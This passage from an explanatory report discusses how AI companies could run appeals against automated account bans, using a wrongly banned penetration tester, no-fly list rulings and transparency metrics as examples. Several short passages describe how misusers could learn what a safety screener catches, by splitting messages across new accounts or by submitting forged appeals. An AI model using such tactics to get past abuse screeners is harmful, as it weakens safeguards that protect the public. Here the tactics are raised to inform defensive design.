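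The survey gives some support for sharing, since people with weekly or monthly exposure reported much less distress than those with daily exposure. But four cases a week falls between those two groups, and nobody has tested whether moving people from daily to weekly exposure makes them healthier. Sharing also means training and counselling 117 people instead of four. A company that chose specialists could limit how long each person stays in the team. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating the type of content and requiring breaks. They cite evidence from other stressful jobs, but their own survey didn't test either measure.

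Blurring has more direct evidence behind it. Savio and colleagues cite three studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without making the work less efficient. It is less useful for AI appeals that consist mostly of text. It can also hide important details, such as the signs of infection that Google's reviewers needed to look for in the photos Mark took of his son for a doctor. A reviewer could start with a blurred image and the user's explanation, and unblur the image only if the explanation didn't settle the case.

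Cheerful distractions can backfire. In one study cited by Savio and colleagues, researchers showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress. The researchers thought that long exposure had worn down these moderators' capacity for compassion and that pleasant pictures couldn't fix that.

The evidence for counselling is mixed. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. About 61% of all the moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued. These comparisons have the same weakness as the ones on exposure. People in distress may be more likely to seek help, which would make a useful service look worse than it is.

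About three in ten moderators worried at least somewhat that the counselling service wasn't confidential, and those moderators reported more distress than the others. A company that wants reviewers to use counselling should keep managers from learning who does. When TaskUs gave its moderators paid time during their shifts for training sessions, 80–90% attended, so making help part of the working day may also reduce the stigma of asking for it.

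Control over pace has the least evidence behind it, although it may be especially important for appeals. Moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who dealt with problems by planning or taking action reported less distress than those who relied on denial or other forms of avoidance, but healthier people may find it easier to plan. Still, reviewers have some action to take if they can pause after a bad case or pass it to a colleague, rather than having to open the next file to meet a quota.

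## How should a review be run, from notice to remedy?

The hardest choice in designing an appeal is how much to tell the user. People can't answer an accusation they don't understand, but misusers can learn from a detailed explanation what the screener detects. For most ordinary bans, a company can safely name the behaviour and the date and show the user the messages that led to the ban. It can disclose its detection methods only to an independent reviewer.

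Suppose a dental clinic hires Leila, a freelance penetration tester, to attack its booking website between 2 and 13 March and report by 20 March. On 4 March she asks a chatbot for working code that exploits a flaw in the site's login page, and that evening a screener closes her account for "cyber abuse". The chatbot company's rules allow security tests that the system's owner has authorised, so the denial is wrongful, but the company doesn't know that yet.

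### Five ways an appeal can fail

A company can have an appeal form and still give Leila no real chance of winning. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge to an automated decision can fail. In her case they would look like this:

- The company gives no reason for closing the account.
- It gives a reason, "cyber abuse", but no evidence that she could check.
- It shows her the evidence but offers no way to appeal.
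- It accepts appeals but publishes no standard for deciding them, so reviewers can do as they like.
- It admits the mistake but doesn't reopen the account.

Stewart argues that laws and researchers have focused on missing reasons and neglected the other four. He examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions in fields such as hiring, housing and benefits. Of the disputes that had ended, people won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least some access to the evidence, and 1 of the 11 in which they had none. In four disputes the organisation gave a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four challenges failed.

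As Stewart acknowledges, the gap probably exaggerates the value of evidence, because lawyers prefer cases they can prove. He also counted people in borderline disputes as having access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which would tend to put stronger cases in that group. The figures fit the idea that people need evidence to win, but they don't show how many more would win if companies disclosed it.

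### Notice

The company can warn Leila before it closes her account, or close it first and explain afterwards. A warning would give her time to send the clinic's contract and save her notes, but it would also give a real attacker time to finish an attack. A company can avoid much of this trade-off by immediately blocking only the suspicious activity, in this case writing attack code, and leaving the rest of the account open for a few days. If it has evidence of an attack in progress, it should close the whole account immediately.

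The company should tell Leila in the notice what it has restricted, whether software made the decision, and how and by when she can appeal. The notice also has to link to an appeal form she can open. Anthropic requires people to log in to appeal, which helps confirm that they control the account but shuts out anyone whose password a thief has changed.

### How much to tell the user

| What the company reveals | What Leila learns | How that helps her | What a misuser could learn |
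|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | "Cyber abuse" | She knows the subject but must guess which job caused the ban | Almost nothing |
| The category of behaviour | She asked for code to break into a website on 4 March | She knows to send the clinic's contract | What kind of request the screener catches |
| The flagged passage | Her exact message about the login page | She can explain the wording, or say that someone else wrote it | Which message the screener caught |
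| Sensitive details, to an independent reviewer only | Nothing more | The reviewer can test evidence she can't see | Nothing, unless the reviewer leaks it |

Naming only the rule protects the screener best. But if Leila worked for three clients that week, she would have to send all three contracts, exposing two clients who have nothing to do with the ban.

Showing a user the passage that caused the closure reveals nothing secret, because the user wrote it. The risk is that someone misusing the system will reword it and try again. Suppose one of an attacker's 200 messages caused the closure. If the company doesn't identify it, the attacker can send half of the messages from a new account, see whether the company closes that account, and keep halving the set. Eight new accounts would be enough to find the message. Withholding the passage therefore does little to stop someone who can open accounts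 for free. It is a bigger obstacle if each account requires a passport, or if the screener looks for a pattern across many messages.

Companies have better reasons to withhold the score, the threshold and the signals that link accounts, since users can't easily discover these. A company that screens for weapons could also show the passage only to the reviewer.

Some researchers favour another form of explanation, which tells people what would have changed the result. Leila might be told, "Your account would have stayed open if you had asked for a description of the flaw instead of working code." Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find that such explanations often don't help people challenge a decision. Many of them can be true at once, so an organisation can choose the one that suits it. Leila's explanation also tells her how to avoid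 another ban, but not whether the first was a mistake. The same explanation would tell a misuser how to get past the screener.

If the problem is a wrong fact, Huang and Grote recommend checking the record with the person. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts. An explanation might never mention the error, but the applicant would spot it if the bank showed her the record. An AI company could likewise show Leila the country, employer and account history it has on file. If it suspects her because she shares a payment card with a banned account, the reviewer could ask, without revealing why, who else uses her card.

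Stewart would go further in fields such as hiring and let people test the system themselves with up to 50 altered versions of their case. A rejected applicant could change her graduation year, for instance, and see whether her score rose. He would not allow this for systems that detect fraud or abuse, because adversaries could use the tests to evade detection. For those systems, he suggests tests by regulators, published error rates, or licensed representatives who examine the system for the user.

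### What happened with the no-fly list

The US government faced the same conflict over its no-fly list, which bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the United States. *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019), a federal appeals court ruling, describes how the government handled complaints before 2015. After a traveller complained, officials reviewed the case and sent a letter that gave no reasons and neither confirmed nor denied that the person was on the list.

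Ten people sued in 2010 after airlines refused to let them board. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon ruled that the procedure for challenging placement on the No Fly List was unconstitutional. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2023) later summarised that decision as requiring the government to tell people whether they are on the list and why. After the ruling, the government told several of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list, which ended about four years of doubt over whether they could fly.

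The government also changed the procedure so that US citizens and permanent residents on the list can learn that they are on it and ask for a second letter. This letter names the criterion they met and may summarise the evidence. They can reply, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) makes the final decision, which a court can review.

Four men still on the list argued that this was not enough. Three had received fairly detailed letters, which cited, for example, alleged weapons training in Somalia. The government told the fourth only that it had concerns about "the nature and purpose" of his travel to Yemen in 2010. All four disputed the reasons, but none submitted evidence. In *Defendants’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015), the government argued that it met its duty by disclosing information "where possible" and giving people a chance to respond. The appeals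 court found that the procedure had been adequate for the four men, or that any error had not harmed their case. The ACLU (2019), the civil liberties group that represented them, objected that none had ever been charged with a crime, yet each had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

According to Fisher, the court lets the government withhold a reason only if the reason is classified and truly affects national security, and if no reasonable substitute would be safe. A substitute could be an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with security clearance. Judges can examine the secret material in private to check the government's claims.

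AI companies have no such duty, but they could adopt a similar rule. A company would then withhold a reason from Leila only if disclosing it would really help misusers evade the screener, and only if neither a summary nor a trusted representative would work instead.

Later cases suggest that even a short reason can help if it is specific. The judges in *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* mention a traveller named Tarhuni. The government told him only that it was concerned about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He replied with a detailed account of what he had done there, which was part of the reason the government removed him from the No Fly List.

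Saad bin Khalid received a vaguer reason. The government had concerns about his "association with a known terrorist organization", which the ruling doesn't name, and about his honesty in an interview ten years earlier. He denied the association and said he had been truthful, but he stayed on the list. The secret evidence against the two men may have been very different, so we can't conclude that Tarhuni got off the list because his reason was more specific. But the specific reason did give him particular trips to account for, as a date and a type of request would tell Leila which job to explain.

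### Evidence to start a review, and evidence to win one

Once Leila replies, the company has to decide how much evidence she must provide before anyone reviews her case. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards. Evidence that shows a serious possibility of error meets the triggering standard, which is enough to start a review. Reversing the decision requires evidence strong enough to meet the overturn standard.

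Leila should meet the standard for triggering a review if she names the clinic and gives dates that match the log. Before overturning the ban, the company should also ask the clinic to confirm the contract. A company that applied the standard for overturning a ban at the start would spend less time on hopeless appeals, but it would turn Leila away if the clinic took a week to reply.

Sorting appeals can still save time. Suppose sorting takes two minutes per appeal and a full review takes 15. If staff set aside 400 of every 1,000 appeals because they contain nothing to investigate, the work falls from 250 hours to about 183. Some of those 400 appeals will come from honest people, so the sorter should ask every appellant in the group for the missing fact before refusing the appeal.

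Leila can accept everything the screener found and still be right to contest the denial. She did ask for attack code, but she had the clinic's permission, so the usual conclusion about such requests doesn't apply to her. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which software rates a vegan as likely to develop chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him.

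People often don't know which facts about their case matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache, who may not think to mention a change in routine until the doctor asks. They suggest case workers who help people build a challenge. An AI company's case worker could tell Leila to send the page of the contract that lists the systems and dates, and to leave out the price. Case workers would add to the cost of each appeal but would help people who can't afford a lawyer. The case worker shouldn't also decide the appeal, because Leila may reveal something damaging while asking for help.

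### Who should decide?

The team that runs the screener knows it best, can decide quickly, and can fix a fault as soon as it finds one. But the team may be reluctant to admit its mistakes, and it is likely to read Leila's messages the way it designed the screener to read them.

A separate team inside the company has less reason to defend the original denial and can still see the logs. But it probably uses the same rulebook and training, so it may repeat the screener's misreadings.

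An outside body has no stake in the first decision, and a company could trust it with details withheld from Leila. But it is slower and more expensive, and it has to rely on the company for the file. Sharing that file creates another privacy risk.

The no-fly list shows that moving the final decision to another office may not add much scrutiny. Before 2015, the centre that compiles the list also decided whether to remove people from it. The head of the TSA now decides, but in *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* the judges noted that his findings closely followed the centre's recommendation. They thought this reasonable because the centre knows the intelligence best. The judges also had no power over the centre itself and could review only the record the TSA had used. An outside reviewer of Leila's ban would be in a similar position if the company supplied only its own summary.

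A separate internal team is the sensible choice for reviewing most bans, provided it can open the original file and contact the user. Outside review is worthwhile when the accusation is serious and the company won't show the user the main evidence.

### The decision and a second look

The reviewer calls the clinic, which confirms the contract, and Leila easily meets the 80% standard suggested earlier for ordinary accounts. The company could send her a one-line answer, which is quicker and gives a misuser no information to exploit. Or it could give a short explanation, such as "the client confirmed the dates and systems", which would help the reviewer's colleagues decide similar cases the same way. If the clinic had not replied, Leila would learn from the explanation what was still missing.

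Stewart proposes that if an organisation hasn't kept the version of the system that made a decision, the person affected should get the benefit of the doubt. That would encourage companies to keep evidence, but someone who misused the system could exploit the rule by destroying evidence. Anthropic, for example, lets banned users delete their accounts. The benefit of the doubt should therefore apply only when the company lost the records. The company should also warn users that deleting an account may ruin their appeal.

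If the reviewer had refused her appeal, Leila might want a second review. This could correct a mistake, but it would make other people wait longer. The company could ask for new evidence, as with any repeat appeal. It should also accept a request that points to something the first reviewer overlooked, and it should give the case to a different reviewer.

A second review doesn't always improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly chose 5–10% of its draft decisions for an internal quality check. The check had no appreciable effect on how often higher courts sent cases back. The second reviewer of a ban from an AI system may need new evidence or different expertise to do better than the first.

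### Remedies beyond an open account

Leila gets her account back on 18 March, after two weeks, with two days left to finish her report. If her subscription costs $100 a month, a refund for those two weeks would be about $50, while losing the clinic as a client could cost her thousands. A company could reasonably object that it can't insure every customer's income for the price of a subscription. It could still offer a full refund for the lost time and a letter telling the clinic that the closure was a mistake.

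The company also has to correct its records. If the "cyber abuse" label stays on Leila's file, the next false alarm may close her account permanently. The screener may also have blocked her payment card or closed the account of a colleague who uses the same card. Restoring linked accounts automatically would spare people a second appeal, but one of them might belong to a real attacker. The company should lift any restriction that rests only on the link to Leila and review the rest separately.

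Some remedies make sense even when doubt remains. The company could restore Leila's access to ordinary chat but keep blocking attack code until the clinic replies. Even if it upheld the ban, it could let her export her notes, except for any working attack code.

### Correcting the screener

Leila's successful appeal shows that the screener misjudged one tester. The company could adjust the screener at once, which might spare the next tester the same denial, or wait for more cases. Waiting is usually safer because one case may be unusual, and a quick change could let real attackers through. People who misuse the system might even win a few appeals with forged contracts to get the company to change the screener so that it stops flagging their methods.

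Engineers should therefore learn mainly from appeals in which someone verified the evidence. They should group these appeals by the reason for the ban and test any change on known attacks before using it. They should fix technical faults at once. If no screener could tell Leila from an attacker by her messages alone, the company needs a way for testers to register contracts in advance.

### What an outsider could check

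| Measure | What it can reveal | How a company could improve the figure without improving reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Denials open to appeal, and appeals received | Whether people can and do use the process | Make the form harder to find, if it wants fewer appeals |
| Overturns by reason for the ban and by month of the ban | Which parts of the screener fail | Reject more appeals |
| Time to a decision, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | How long people go without access | Send instant refusals |
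| Share of appeals decided by a person | How much of the work software does | Have staff click "confirm" |
| Blind re-review of granted and refused appeals | How often reviewers are wrong in each direction | Choose easy cases for the sample |

The company should record each overturned ban under the month it issued the ban, and separately count bans overturned because of new evidence, such as Leila's.

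Agarwal and colleagues point out that if only 1% of denials qualify for an appeal, the company can overturn at most 1% of denials, however poor the screener is. They also warn against defining accuracy as the share of decisions the company didn't overturn, because rejecting appeals would raise that figure.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend blind re-review of granted appeals, in which a second person decides without knowing the first result, to find out how many the company should have refused. Refused appeals need the same check, and for Anthropic checking them would probably matter more. Suppose Anthropic had decided all 398,000 of its appeals from early 2026, and its reviewers were wrong in 10% of the 42,000 they granted and 5% of those they refused. They would have restored 4,200 accounts by mistake and wrongly kept about 17,800 closed.

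A sample of 400 refused appeals with 20 mistakes would put the error rate between about 3% and 8%. Even this rough estimate would give outsiders far more information than they have now. An auditor should choose the sample, because a company that picks its own cases can leave out the embarrassing ones.

Anthropic's worldwide figures include only two of the measures in the table, appeals and overturns. Its EU reports follow standard templates, although Anthropic says their format doesn't always suit a service like Claude. In these templates, companies report the accuracy of their automated removals and how they measured it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, EU law doesn't require a company to set an accuracy target in advance, so outsiders may have no target to check these figures against.
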